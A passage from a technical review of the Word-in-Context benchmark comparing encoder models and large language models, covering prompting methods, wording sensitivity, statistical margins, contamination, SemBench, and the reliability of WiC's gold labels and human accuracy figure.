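### Training on sense definitions as well as pairs

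Word-in-context datasets are small compared with some collections of sense-labelled sentences. *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models* (Mujko and Schlechtweg, 2026) tests whether an encoder can learn from both. The experiments use the same base model, target markers and type of loss as XL-LEXEME.

Their method treats both tasks as a comparison of two texts. For a word-in-context pair, the texts are two sentences, such as "She can book a flight" and "He read a book", and the answer is "same" if their cosine similarity is above a tuned threshold. For WSD, the texts are a sentence and a definition, such as "to arrange in advance". The method uses the encoder to compare the sentence with each available definition and picks the closest.

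The WSD data came from FEWS, a dataset with about 200,000 training pairs. The word-in-context data came from WiC (about 5,400 training pairs), the English part of MCL-WiC (8,000) and XL-LEXEME's English training data (13,400). The table gives accuracy on each set's word-in-context test.

| Training data | WiC | MCL-WiC | XL-LEXEME's English data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.9% | 65.3% | 58.5% |
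| Word-in-context pairs only | 68.1% | 88.9% | 79.0% |
| Pairs and a similar amount of WSD data | 69.5% | 89.0% | 79.2% |
| Pairs and all the WSD data | 71.4% | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| All the WSD data only | 69.3% | 86.0% | 75.4% |

This encoder's score rises most when it gets any training at all. Without training, it does barely better than guessing on WiC, and that score would be a misleading basis for judging what it can learn about word senses.

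The most surprising result, in the last row, is that an encoder never trained on word-in-context pairs scored 69.3% on WiC, slightly more than one trained on WiC itself. Mujko and Schlechtweg argue that definitions are richer training data because they tie a word to an explicit meaning, while a pair only relates one context to another.

That may be right, but the WSD data was about 37 times the size of the WiC data, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the data's type from the effect of its amount. The 1.2-point lead amounts to only about 17 of WiC's 1,400 test pairs. On the other two tests, the encoder trained only on WSD did worse than the one trained on pairs.

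Adding WSD data to the pairs helped most on WiC, which has the smallest training set. On MCL-WiC, the gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points mean one or two more correct answers in a test of 1,000 pairs. Adding all the WSD data to XL-LEXEME's English pairs lowered the score slightly.

Learning also carried over in the other direction. Encoders trained only on pairs chose the right definition for 47% to 48% of the FEWS test items, compared with 31% for the untrained encoder and 67% for the one trained on WSD data. This suggests that training on pairs teaches an encoder something about word senses, not only the format of the test.

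### Asking a generative model

A generative model can write out its answer, but a tester can also get one from the model's probabilities. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The tester can present the two sentences and the question, then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.20 for the "justify" pair, and 0.45 and 0.05 for the "air" pair, with the rest spread over other words. "Yes" is more likely than "no" in both cases, so the model would call both pairs "same" and get "justify" wrong. But the odds in favour of "yes" are only 1.5 to 1 for "justify", compared with 9 to 1 for "air". If the tester requires odds of at least 3 to 1 to count an answer as "same", both answers are correct.

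Comparing the likelihoods of "yes" and "no" gives a number for each pair, much as cosine similarity does, so the tester can tune a threshold on development data. The score then mostly measures how well those numbers separate same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs. If the threshold is fixed at even odds instead, the score also depends on any general leaning towards "yes" or "no". The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides, and the tester has to decide how to treat variants such as "Yes" and "yes".

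Direct prompting is the more common method and needs only the model's reply. The tester asks for a one-word answer and compares it with the gold label. This takes no training, but the tester needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format. *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task* (Hayashi, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no with a short reason, and 587 of 638 replies began with "yes" or "no". Counting the other 51 as wrong could lower measured accuracy by as much as 8 points.

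In step-by-step prompting, the model works out what the word means in each sentence before it answers. According to Hayashi's later paper, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on WiC's development set when Wang and Zhao gave it a prompt with detailed steps and worked examples. It had scored 72.3% on the same set with Hayashi's direct prompt.

The 12-point difference shows how much a prompt can matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the worked examples also show the model how WiC separates "same" from "different". The experiments by Zhou and colleagues have a similar problem because their higher-scoring prompts included both a request for reasoning and a list of senses. To measure the effect of the reasoning steps alone, a tester would have to keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

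### How the wording changes the answers

In a 2025 experiment, Hayashi kept the task fixed and varied one adjective in the prompt. Four prompts named the target word, gave the two sentences and asked whether the meanings were "identical", "the same", "similar" or "related", each using one of these words. Four reversed prompts asked whether the meanings were "distinct", "different", "dissimilar" or "unrelated", and Hayashi flipped those answers before scoring them. None of the prompts included worked examples or a list of senses.

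Hayashi ran all eight versions on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models are now well behind the leading systems, so the experiment is more useful for studying the effect of wording than for ranking models. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the WiC test set and, in brackets, the share of pairs that the model called "same", calculated from Hayashi's figures. The correct share is 50%.

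| Adjective in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| identical | 75.5% (43%) | 61.6% (22%) | 64.8% (34%) | 63.3% (47%) |
| the same | 76.9% (46%) | 66.1% (36%) | 66.1% (50%) | 61.1% (31%) |
| similar | 77.6% (51%) | 65.1% (48%) | 65.3% (62%) | 58.6% (77%) |
| related | 75.9% (61%) | 59.2% (79%) | 55.9% (87%) | 52.7% (93%) |
| distinct | 76.7% (53%) | 49.9% (1%) | 50.0% (0%) | 51.4% (8%) |
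| different | 76.5% (55%) | 60.3% (19%) | 51.5% (2%) | 51.9% (4%) |
| dissimilar | 75.6% (57%) | 64.7% (54%) | 53.2% (4%) | 55.2% (34%) |
| unrelated | 73.1% (66%) | 61.9% (78%) | 61.1% (48%) | 50.7% (94%) |

GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 73.1% and 77.6%, but its answers changed more than that range suggests. Hayashi tracked the changes using precision (the share of a model's "same" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of pairs with the same sense that the model labels "same"). A strict word such as "identical" should produce few "same" answers, most of them correct, while a loose word such as "related" should produce more, with more mistakes.

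As expected, GPT-4o's precision fell from 79.6% with "identical" to 71.4% with "related", while its recall rose from 68.6% to 86.4%. With the reversed prompts, fewer pairs should count as "unrelated" than as "distinct", because two meanings can be distinct and still related. GPT-4o's precision fell from 75.3% with "distinct" to 67.4% with "unrelated", and its recall rose from 79.6% to 89.4%. Its precision and recall followed the expected order within both groups of adjectives.

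The smaller models were far less stable. When the prompt used the word "distinct", Mistral called all 1,400 pairs "different" and scored exactly 50%. GPT-3.5 did nearly the same. Llama called 31% of the pairs "same" when the prompt asked about "the same" meaning and 77% when it asked about "similar" meanings. Hayashi couldn't explain the jump.

Hayashi also measured how well each model's answers agreed across the eight prompts, using Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. GPT-4o reached 0.774, GPT-3.5 0.262, Mistral 0.142 and Llama 0.046. So Llama's answers under one wording were almost useless for predicting its answers under another.

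It's tempting to conclude that Mistral loses its grasp of word meaning when the question contains a negative adjective. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to check. It separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one of the answers. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of "same" pairs that get the answer "same", and F is the share of "different" pairs that wrongly get it. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, whether the guesser prefers "same" or "different".

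Calculated from Hayashi's figures, GPT-4o's d′ is between 1.4 and 1.5 for all eight adjectives. The choice of adjective changed how readily the model answered "same" but hardly affected how well it distinguished same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs. Mistral's d′ is about 0.83 for "identical", "the same" and "similar", even though its share of "same" answers rose from 34% to 62%.

With "dissimilar", Mistral's accuracy was only 53.2%, but its d′ is about 0.9. It called just 57 pairs "same", and 51 of those answers were correct. That is a small number to base an estimate on, but it suggests that Mistral has some ability to tell the pairs apart and almost never answers "same" when asked that question.

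Wording also affects how well the models tell "same" pairs from "different" ones. Mistral's d′ drops to about 0.6 for "related" and "unrelated", and Llama's falls steadily from 0.68 for "identical" to 0.43 for "related". For "distinct", Mistral gave the same answer every time, so its d′ can't be calculated. A score near 50% from a single prompt can therefore come from poor ability to tell the pairs apart or from a strong preference for one answer, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Reporting accuracy separately for "same" and "different" pairs would let readers check.

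In Hayashi's published template, the adjective in the first sentence changes, but a later instruction still tells the model to answer "T" if the meanings are "identical". If the models received that text as printed, the prompt with "related" gave them two conflicting standards. The adjectives clearly had an effect even so, but some of the instability may come from that conflict.

Hayashi recommends "the same" for anyone using a single wording, partly because the four models agreed with one another most with that wording. Choosing a wording is much like choosing a threshold, so trying several is also reasonable if the choice depends only on development data. For GPT-4o, "different" did best on the development set and scored 76.5% on the test set. Reporting the highest test score instead, 77.6% with "similar", would add about a point through selection alone.

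Combining prompts helped little. Hayashi trained a classifier on the answers from different models and prompt wordings, and the best combination, three GPT-4o prompts, reached 78.1%. This fits the finding that changing the wording mostly shifts GPT-4o's boundary between "same" and "different" and adds little new information.

### Describing the meanings first

In the 2024 study, Hayashi had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short texts describing the meanings of the target word in each pair, then used a separate BERT classifier to predict the label from those texts.

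Hayashi used two kinds of prompt. A "direct" prompt asked whether the meanings were identical and requested a one-sentence reason. A "contrast" prompt asked the model to contrast the word's core senses in the two sentences, without asking for a verdict.

One WiC pair with the gold label "different" consists of "Excite the neurons" and a sentence about fireworks that "excited anyone present". Under the direct prompt, GPT-4 replied that the meaning was the same because both sentences involve causing a heightened response. Under the contrast prompt, it described a physical or biological process in the first sentence and an emotional response in the second. Both descriptions are reasonable. GPT-4 could describe the difference that WiC's label depends on, but it didn't treat that difference as a change of meaning.

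Models often seem to describe a pair correctly but give an answer that doesn't match the gold label. Hayashi read the models' descriptions of 100 pairs and judged 90 to 96 of them valid, depending on the model and the prompt. Yet GPT-4's yes-or-no answers under the direct prompt matched the gold labels for only 72.6% of the development pairs. Most of the mismatches must therefore come from where the model drew the line between same and different senses, or from doubtful gold labels, rather than from misunderstanding the sentences.

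For the second stage, Hayashi trained the BERT classifier on WiC's training pairs, each with a description attached. Hayashi left out the description's opening "yes" or "no" so that the classifier couldn't copy it. Without descriptions, the classifier scored 67.3% on the test set. It scored 70.3% with GPT-3.5's contrast descriptions and 71.8% with GPT-4's. GPT-4's direct descriptions gave the highest score, 73.3%.

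The direct descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them still revealed the verdict. In the sample of 100, 41 of GPT-4's direct descriptions contained an expression such as "the same meaning" after the opening word, compared with 7 of its contrast descriptions. The classifier could have learned to detect these expressions. The contrast descriptions are a cleaner test, and they added about 3 points with GPT-3.5 and 4.5 with GPT-4.

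When GPT-3.5 answered the question itself, it scored 61.9%, compared with 70.3% for the classifier using GPT-3.5's contrast descriptions. The classifier scored 67.3% without any descriptions, so they account for only 3 points of the 8.4-point gap. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on its own, higher than the classifier did with GPT-4's descriptions. The two-stage method's score therefore reflects both how much useful information a model can put into words and how well BERT learns WiC's boundary between same and different senses from the training pairs.

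### Reading a model without asking

A tester can also skip the question and read the vectors inside a generative model, as with an encoder. But most generative models process text from left to right, so a word's vector contains no information about the words after it. In "justify the margins", the target word "justify" comes first, so its vector would be the same as in "justify the expense", and no threshold or classifier could tell the two uses apart.

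Feng and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to give the model the same text twice and take the vector from the second copy, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The other is to train the model further so that it can use context on both sides.

Feng and colleagues tested the second approach on two Llama models, using tasks such as predicting from another word's vector whether the subject of a sentence was animate. The approach helped the models use later words but weakened their use of earlier ones. Further contrastive training helped them keep both abilities.

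The score also depends on which layer the vectors come from. A model computes a new vector for each word at every layer, and Feng and colleagues used the last layer because they expected it to contain the most context. But *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study by Liu and others (not the team behind AM2iCo) that used WiC to examine all 32 layers of a Llama 2 model. Information about word meaning peaked at around layers 6 to 8, perhaps because the later layers of a generative model prepare its prediction of the next word. A low score from the last layer alone could therefore underestimate what the model represents.

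Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested models in two ways without asking them questions. They studied "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation, or a belief about what is likely. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex has to be there or that he is probably there.

Their first method averaged a model's vectors for labelled examples of each sense to get one typical vector per sense, then assigned each new use to the closer of the two. A tester could adapt this to a same-or-different test by assigning a sense to the word in each sentence and checking whether the two senses match. That requires labelled examples of every sense, which a word-in-context dataset doesn't supply.

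The left-to-right limit can greatly affect the results. When an earlier sentence made the sense clear, GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, got 97% of the uses of "must" right. On a different dataset, of standalone sentences, it got 44%, because it treated nearly every "must" as an obligation. RoBERTa, an encoder that uses context on both sides, got 90% on the same sentences. Başar and colleagues think the words after "must", such as "be" or "have", help identify the sense, and GPT-2's vector for "must" can't include them.

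Their second method used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a model:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | context)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5. Başar and colleagues compared the surprisal of "may" or "must" across pairs of passages. The two passages in each pair ended in the same words, including "may" or "must", but their openings called for different senses of that word.

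The larger models assigned lower surprisal to "may" when it expressed a belief and to "must" when it expressed an obligation. Those are also the more common senses in general English text, accounting for 83% and 84% of uses in the corpora that Başar and colleagues cite. Surprisal can therefore show which sense a model treats as more likely, but that may reflect frequency as much as understanding of the sentence. The method also doesn't produce a same-or-different answer, and it needs passages with matching endings, so a tester can't simply apply it to WiC's pairs.

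## How encoder models and large language models compare

In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC's test set, about the same as random guessing. BERT, an encoder several hundred times smaller, had scored 69.6% the year before. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports trying several ways of phrasing the task, none of which worked well.

BERT's higher score doesn't show that encoders understood word senses better than large language models did, because BERT was trained on 5,428 labelled pairs from the same dictionaries as the test, while GPT-3 had only 32 in its prompt.

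### Scores since 2019

In *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected the main test scores of that period from SuperGLUE's leaderboard. Their list includes iPET, from *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), and a later variant, ADAPET, both methods for training small models on only 32 labelled pairs. The highest scores for GPT-4 come from *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhao, 2023). In *SemBench*, Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models, of which Qwen3 32B did best on WiC.

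In the table, "all" means WiC's full training set of 5,428 pairs. Scores from before 2025 are historical, because newer models have long since replaced the models tested.

| Year | Model | Labelled WiC pairs used | Split | Prompt or method | Accuracy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 (history) | BERT | All | Test | Fine-tuning | 69.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2019 (history) | RoBERTa | All | Test | Fine-tuning | 69.9% | Wang and colleagues |
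| 2020 (history) | GPT-3 | 32, in the prompt | Test | Question with examples | 49.4% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| 2020 (history) | GPT-3 | A few, in the prompt | Development | Question with examples | 55.3% | MT-NLG's developers |
| 2020 (history) | iPET | 32 | Test | Fine-tuning | 49.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2021 (history) | ADAPET | 32 | Test | Fine-tuning | 53.5% | Wang and colleagues |
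| By 2021 (history) | DeBERTa | All | Test | Fine-tuning | 76.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| By 2021 (history) | T5 | All | Test | Fine-tuning | 76.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2021 (history) | T5-Large with UDG | None, only machine-written pairs | Test | Fine-tuning | 67.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2021 (history) | T5 with UDG | All, plus machine-written pairs | Test | Fine-tuning | 77.9% | Wang and colleagues |
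| 2022 (history) | MT-NLG 530B | A few, in the prompt | Development | Question with examples | 58.5% | MT-NLG's developers |
| 2023 (history) | GPT-4 | None | 600 development pairs | "Let's think step by step" | 82.0% | Wang and Zhao |
| 2023 (history) | GPT-4 | 5, in the prompt | 600 development pairs | Metacognitive prompting | 84.3% | Wang and Zhao |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | None | Test | Short question, best of eight wordings | 77.6% | Hayashi |
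| 2026 | XLM-R encoder | All, plus WSD data | Test | Fine-tuning | 71.4% | Mujko and Schlechtweg |
| 2026 | Qwen3 32B | None | English WiC | Comparing definitions the model wrote | 70.6% | Zubillaga and colleagues |

Nobody appears to have published a WiC score for the leading commercial models of 2026. The GPT-4o version in the table dates from May 2024. The lack of newer scores doesn't suggest that newer models are weak, because Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already matched specialised WSD systems.

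GPT-3 appears twice because two different scores have been reported for it. The 55.3% comes from a table by the developers of MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, and appears to be a development-set score. MT-NLG's own score in that table, 58.46%, matches 373 correct answers out of the 638 questions in the development set, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 1,400 in the test set.

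Guessing on the 638 development pairs would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts, so GPT-3's 55.3% was slightly better than chance, but its 49.4% on the larger test set was not. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-3's developers settled on a prompt wording that happened to suit the development set.

The same table gives GPT-3 a score of 0% with no examples in the prompt. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so the scoring procedure presumably didn't accept GPT-3's replies as answers.

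### 5,428 labelled pairs against 32

Training on thousands of WiC pairs teaches a model where WordNet divides senses, how to interpret very short dictionary phrases, and that half the answers are "same". GPT-3 had to learn all of this from 32 examples.

iPET and ADAPET show how encoders perform when trained on only 32 labelled pairs. Both train ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to fill in a blank with "yes" or "no" after a question about whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. They scored 49.3% and 53.5%. With as little labelled data as GPT-3 had, these encoders did about as badly, even though iPET could also learn from unlabelled pairs.

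T5, which writes its answer as text, scored 76.9% after fine-tuning on the full training set. The encoder DeBERTa scored 76.4%, a difference of seven pairs out of 1,400. T5 was much larger than DeBERTa, with 11 billion parameters. Still, the gap between them is far smaller than the 20 points between BERT and GPT-3.

Wang and colleagues also got better results from a language model without using human labels. Their method, Unsupervised Data Generation (UDG), gives a large language model up to 32 WiC pairs without their labels and a description of the desired label, and the model writes a new pair to fit that label. T5-Large trained on these generated pairs scored 67.5% on the test set, about two points below BERT trained on all the human-labeled pairs.

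They conclude that language models contain knowledge that prompting with a few examples fails to draw out. That seems right, with two qualifications. The model that wrote the pairs was an in-house Google model, not GPT-3, and T5-Large must have contributed some of the knowledge.

One older result does favour encoders. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got about 64% by applying only a similarity threshold to BERT's vectors, so those vectors already contained some usable information about senses. But they had tuned the threshold on labelled pairs, while MT-NLG's developers took whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability. A general bias towards one answer could therefore have lowered MT-NLG's score.

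### GPT-4 and metacognitive prompting

The highest score in the table, 84.3%, comes from metacognitive prompting, which has a model check its own reasoning. The prompt has five steps: work out what the word means in both sentences, make a preliminary judgment, reassess it, give a final answer with reasons, and state a level of confidence.

Wang and Zhao illustrate the steps with "go" in a sentence about a washing machine that won't go unless it's plugged in and another about a day that went well. The worked answer describes the first use as the operation of a machine and the second as the progress of events. After a check of this first impression, the final answer is "false", with a stated confidence of 83%.

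Their other results show that this procedure accounts for little of GPT-4's score. GPT-4 scored 82.0% with no worked examples and only the instruction "Let's think step by step". The five steps raised that to 83.6%, and adding five worked examples raised it to 84.3%, a total gain of about 14 pairs out of 600. Worked examples therefore explain very little of the 12-point gap between GPT-4's 84.3% and the 72.3% it got with Hayashi's direct prompt.

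Reasoning before answering might explain more of it, but the evidence from other models is mixed. Zhou and colleagues prompted their six models to write an explanation before answering, without giving them a list of senses. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 78.5% on pairs with clearly distinct senses, but fell slightly, from 67.7% to 66.8%, on pairs with finer distinctions, which they built from WordNet much as WiC was built. They suggest that writing an explanation can make a model focus on small differences between the sentences that the dictionary doesn't count as differences in sense.

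Wang and Zhao's scores for weaker models are also surprisingly high. They report 76.9% for GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step instruction, while Hayashi got no more than 64.4% on the development set with any of eight wordings. Another team, which Hayashi cites, got 62.1%. Wang and Zhao also report 75.2% for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, close to what GPT-4o scored with a short question.

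They say they reported the best result of several runs. That tends to inflate scores, but probably not by 12 points, because their settings make a model's answers nearly the same each time. Until someone repeats the experiment, 84.3% is better treated as the top of GPT-4's range than as a typical score.

### Prompted models on tweets

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) compared 13 prompted language models with RoBERTa-large, an encoder they fine-tuned on labelled pairs. They tested the models on 344 pairs from TempoWiC. They gave the prompted models no examples in the prompts and averaged each one's score over five wordings of the prompt.

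Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 62.3. Among the prompted models, the open FLAN-T5-Large did best at 56.9, while GPT-3.5 scored 44.2 and GPT-4 only 21.2. Ziems and colleagues caution that they included RoBERTa to show how useful prompting is in practice, not to compare the methods fairly. A social scientist with labelled tweets may reasonably want to know which approach scores higher, but RoBERTa's lead doesn't show that it had a better grasp of word senses before fine-tuning.

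GPT-4's score of 21.2 is too low to be explained by poor understanding. The sample seems to have had equal numbers of both labels, since several models scored almost exactly 33.3, the score a constant answer gets on balanced data. A model could therefore beat GPT-4 by answering "same" every time, regardless of the words. To score as low as GPT-4 did, a model has to give many replies that the scoring program can't match to an answer, or systematically reverse the labels.

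Giving the FLAN models a few examples produced erratic results. FLAN-UL2 scored 41.6 with no examples, 62.5 with three and 34.6 with five. The 62.5 is slightly above RoBERTa's score, but it is the best of 12 results from six models, each tested with three and with five examples. Picking the highest of 12 unstable scores on the test data is likely to select one that is high partly by chance.

### How much of a difference is luck

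A test set is a sample of all the pairs someone might have chosen, so a model's score depends partly on which pairs happened to be in it. If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

By this calculation, a score of 77.6% on WiC's 1,400 test pairs has a margin of about 2.2 points either way. For a score of 84.3%, the margin is 2.9 points on the 600 development pairs that Wang and Zhao used, and would be 2.8 on the full set of 638. For scores around 60% on the 344 tweets, the margin is about 5 points for accuracy and probably similar for macro-F1. The real uncertainty for the tweet scores is larger because many of the tweets share a target word.

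The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because chance affects both. When Wang and colleagues added machine-written pairs to the training data, T5's score rose from 76.9% to 77.9%. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 1,400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.1 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance.

But both versions took the same test, and that makes a better method possible. Most pairs tell us nothing about which of two models is better, because both get them right or both get them wrong. A paired test, of which McNemar's test is the standard version, ignores those pairs. It counts the pairs that only the first model got right (b) and the pairs that only the second got right (c), and calculates:

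z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the models are equally good, b and c should be about the same, and z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Hayashi's results provide an example, although they compare two prompts rather than two models. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 638 development pairs rose from 60.5% to 63.6% when the prompt's wording changed from "identical" to "the same". If we treat these as separate tests, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.3 points, so the 3.1-point gain looks like noise.

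But Hayashi also counted the answers that switched from "different" to "same". There were 84 of them, of which 52 became right and 32 became wrong. That gives z = 20/√84, or about 2.2, so the gain is probably real. (Hayashi's count leaves out switches in the other direction, but 20 extra correct answers account for the whole rise, so there were probably few of them.)

The result depends on how often the two sets of answers differ. If the same gain of 20 had come from 200 pairs on which only one set of answers was right, z would be only 1.4. Two percentages don't show how often the answers differ, so researchers have good reason to publish a model's answer to every pair.

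Both calculations account only for the choice of test pairs. A different prompt could also change the 2.2-point margin, since changing the prompt made a difference of more than 10 points for some models in Hayashi's study.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include the test, a problem known as contamination. WiC is particularly exposed because its dictionary sentences and test labels are both free to download.

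Encoders and large language models are trained on different text, which affects the comparison. BERT was pretrained mainly on books and Wikipedia before WiC existed, so it can't have been trained on the finished pairs until fine-tuning. GPT-4o was trained on a much larger and more recent collection of web text.

In Hayashi's tests, GPT-4o averaged 77.2% on WiC's training set, 75.8% on the development set and 76.0% on the test set over the eight wordings. A model that had memorised the labels and used them would score close to 100%, so GPT-4o can't have done this for most pairs. It could still have remembered some labels, and the similar scores don't rule that out, since all three sets have been online for the same length of time.

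Zhou and colleagues avoided the original WiC for this reason and built 1,185 new pairs covering 924 words. With no list of senses and no explanation, Llama 3 70B scored highest, at 75.1%, and Llama 3 8B lowest, at 59.1%. The new pairs prevent a model from relying on memorized WiC pairs and labels. But their sentences are still WordNet examples, so a model could rely on having memorized which sense WordNet lists each one under.

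A stronger safeguard is to write new sentences, or collect them from text that appeared after the model's training ended, and keep the labels private.

### SemBench, a test without example sentences

Zubillaga and colleagues designed SemBench as a cheaper alternative that needs only dictionary definitions and an encoder to compare them. The procedure takes one sense of an ambiguous word and asks a language model to write a sentence using the word in that sense. The model then defines the word as it is used in that sentence. The encoder compares this definition with the dictionary's definitions of the original sense and of another sense of the same word. The model passes if its definition is closer to the one for the original sense.

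The test suits languages whose dictionaries have few example sentences, and it can use different words each time. Contamination is still possible, because a model that has memorised a dictionary could write a suitable sentence and then recite the definition it started from. The model also chooses its own sentence, so it never has to interpret a difficult one that somebody else wrote.

For English, SemBench ranked the 12 models much as WiC did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.930. Qwen3 14B's rank differed most, at second on SemBench and fifth on WiC, but this difference means little because only 0.6 points separated second place from fifth on WiC. SemBench scores ranged more widely, from 67.0% to 93.9%, compared with 57.4% to 70.6% on WiC.

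The 0.930 agreement is less impressive than it looks. To get the WiC scores, Zubillaga and colleagues had each model define the word in both sentences, rather than answer yes or no, and counted a pair as "same" if the same encoder rated the two definitions as similar enough. Both rankings therefore depend on how well a model writes definitions and how that encoder rates them. The models also ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and almost any language test would rank most of the large ones above most of the small ones.

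The correlation was lower in Spanish (0.765) and Basque (0.657). Every model scored between 50% and 57% on the Basque word-in-context test, so its ranking of them was partly random. SemBench put the larger Latxa model, trained specially for Basque, clearly first, as one would at least expect. Zubillaga and colleagues tested no commercial models, so it isn't known whether SemBench can separate the strongest ones.

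### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how well an encoder and a large language model tell word senses apart, a tester should give both the same labelled pairs. Ideally, the tester would repeat the comparison with different numbers of pairs, such as 32, 500 and all 5,428, because one model may learn faster while the other reaches a higher final score. If neither model gets any training, both still need a threshold, one for the encoder's similarities and one for the language model's odds of "yes" over "no". The tester should set both thresholds on the same development pairs.

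The tester should also choose the prompt and the rule for interpreting replies before looking at the test set, and count the replies that don't fit the rule. Both models must then answer the same test pairs, made from sentences that could not have been in either model's training data. The tester should report accuracy separately for "same" and "different" pairs.

The test set also has to be large enough. Suppose one model is truly 2 points more accurate than another, and on 20% of pairs only one of them is right. A paired test would then need about 3,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly three times as many as WiC's test set contains.

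## Wrong labels and the human accuracy figure

Even a carefully matched comparison depends on the gold labels. Where a label is wrong, only the wrong answer earns a point. This affects people as well as models, so the 80% human accuracy figure for WiC also reflects the quality of the labels.

### Where the 80% comes from

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave four annotators 100 test pairs each. None was a lexicographer or had a dictionary, so they didn't know how many senses a word had or where WordNet divided them. Their answers matched 79, 79, 80 and 82 of the gold labels. Two of the annotators shared 50 pairs and agreed on 80% of them.

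To make the task easier to understand, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados asked annotators whether the two uses would belong to the same dictionary entry. This wording is odd because a dictionary usually has one entry for "bed" that covers both the furniture and the river bottom. An annotator who took the question literally would answer "same" too often. Judging by the scores, this probably didn't happen much, but a clearer question might have produced a different figure.

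The human accuracy figure also depends on which pairs WiC kept. On 100 of the pairs removed by pruning, two annotators agreed with only 56 and 58 of the labels. Pruning removed only pairs labelled "different", so each annotator presumably saw one meaning in more than 40 pairs where WordNet lists two. If WiC had kept such pairs, the human figure would have been lower even with equally good annotators.

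Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados present 80% as an estimate of the upper bound of human performance, but they add that people would have scored substantially higher with access to sense definitions. Without the definitions, people had to guess which uses of a word the dictionary lists as separate senses.

### Why a score above 80% doesn't beat people

GPT-4's best reported score, 84.3%, is higher than the human figure, and Hayashi describes it as surpassing human performance. But GPT-4's lead is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is nearly 5 points. The human figure has a margin of about 4 points because it comes from only 400 answers, and GPT-4's score has a margin of about 3.

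Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that comparisons like this one are unfair to people for other reasons. WiC's annotators judged about 350 different test pairs, while models usually take the whole test. Models can also learn statistical patterns in a dataset that people have no chance to pick up. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of labelled pairs, while the annotators had seen none.

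For most tasks in SuperGLUE, the human score comes from a majority vote, but for WiC it is an average of individual scores. If five people were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but the majority vote would probably still be right more than 80% of the time.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a way to estimate how accurate people might be against true answers that nobody observes directly. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they can't both be right more often than they agree. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the product of their accuracies can't exceed their agreement rate either. WiC's two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs they both labeled, so if they were also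 equally accurate, each could have been right at most √0.80, or about 89%, of the time.

Under this test, a model counts as better than people only if it scores above that bound, which a score of 84.3% does not. The bound is rough because, with only 50 shared pairs, it could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Xu and colleagues also designed the test for labels that come from several people's votes, whereas WiC's come from dictionaries. The test also assumes that every pair has one true answer, which is doubtful for some polysemous words.

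A model that scores above 80% may be better than the annotators at predicting how the dictionary sorts its examples into senses, without understanding the words any better.

### Labels that readers reject

One WiC pair tests the word "criticism" in "The senator received severe criticism from his opponent" and in a sentence about a politician who received public criticism for a controversial stance. The gold label is "different". Declerck and colleagues object that in both sentences the word means disapproval that points out faults.

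They also showed six WiC pairs to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen.

| Target word | Contexts | Gold label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| line | "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" / "A dedicated line" | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love | "A mother's love is not easily shaken" / "The theater was her first love" | Different | 9 | 16 |
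| work | "This dough does not work easily" / "Work the phones" | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep" / "She fell to pieces after she lost her work" | Same | 7 | 17 |
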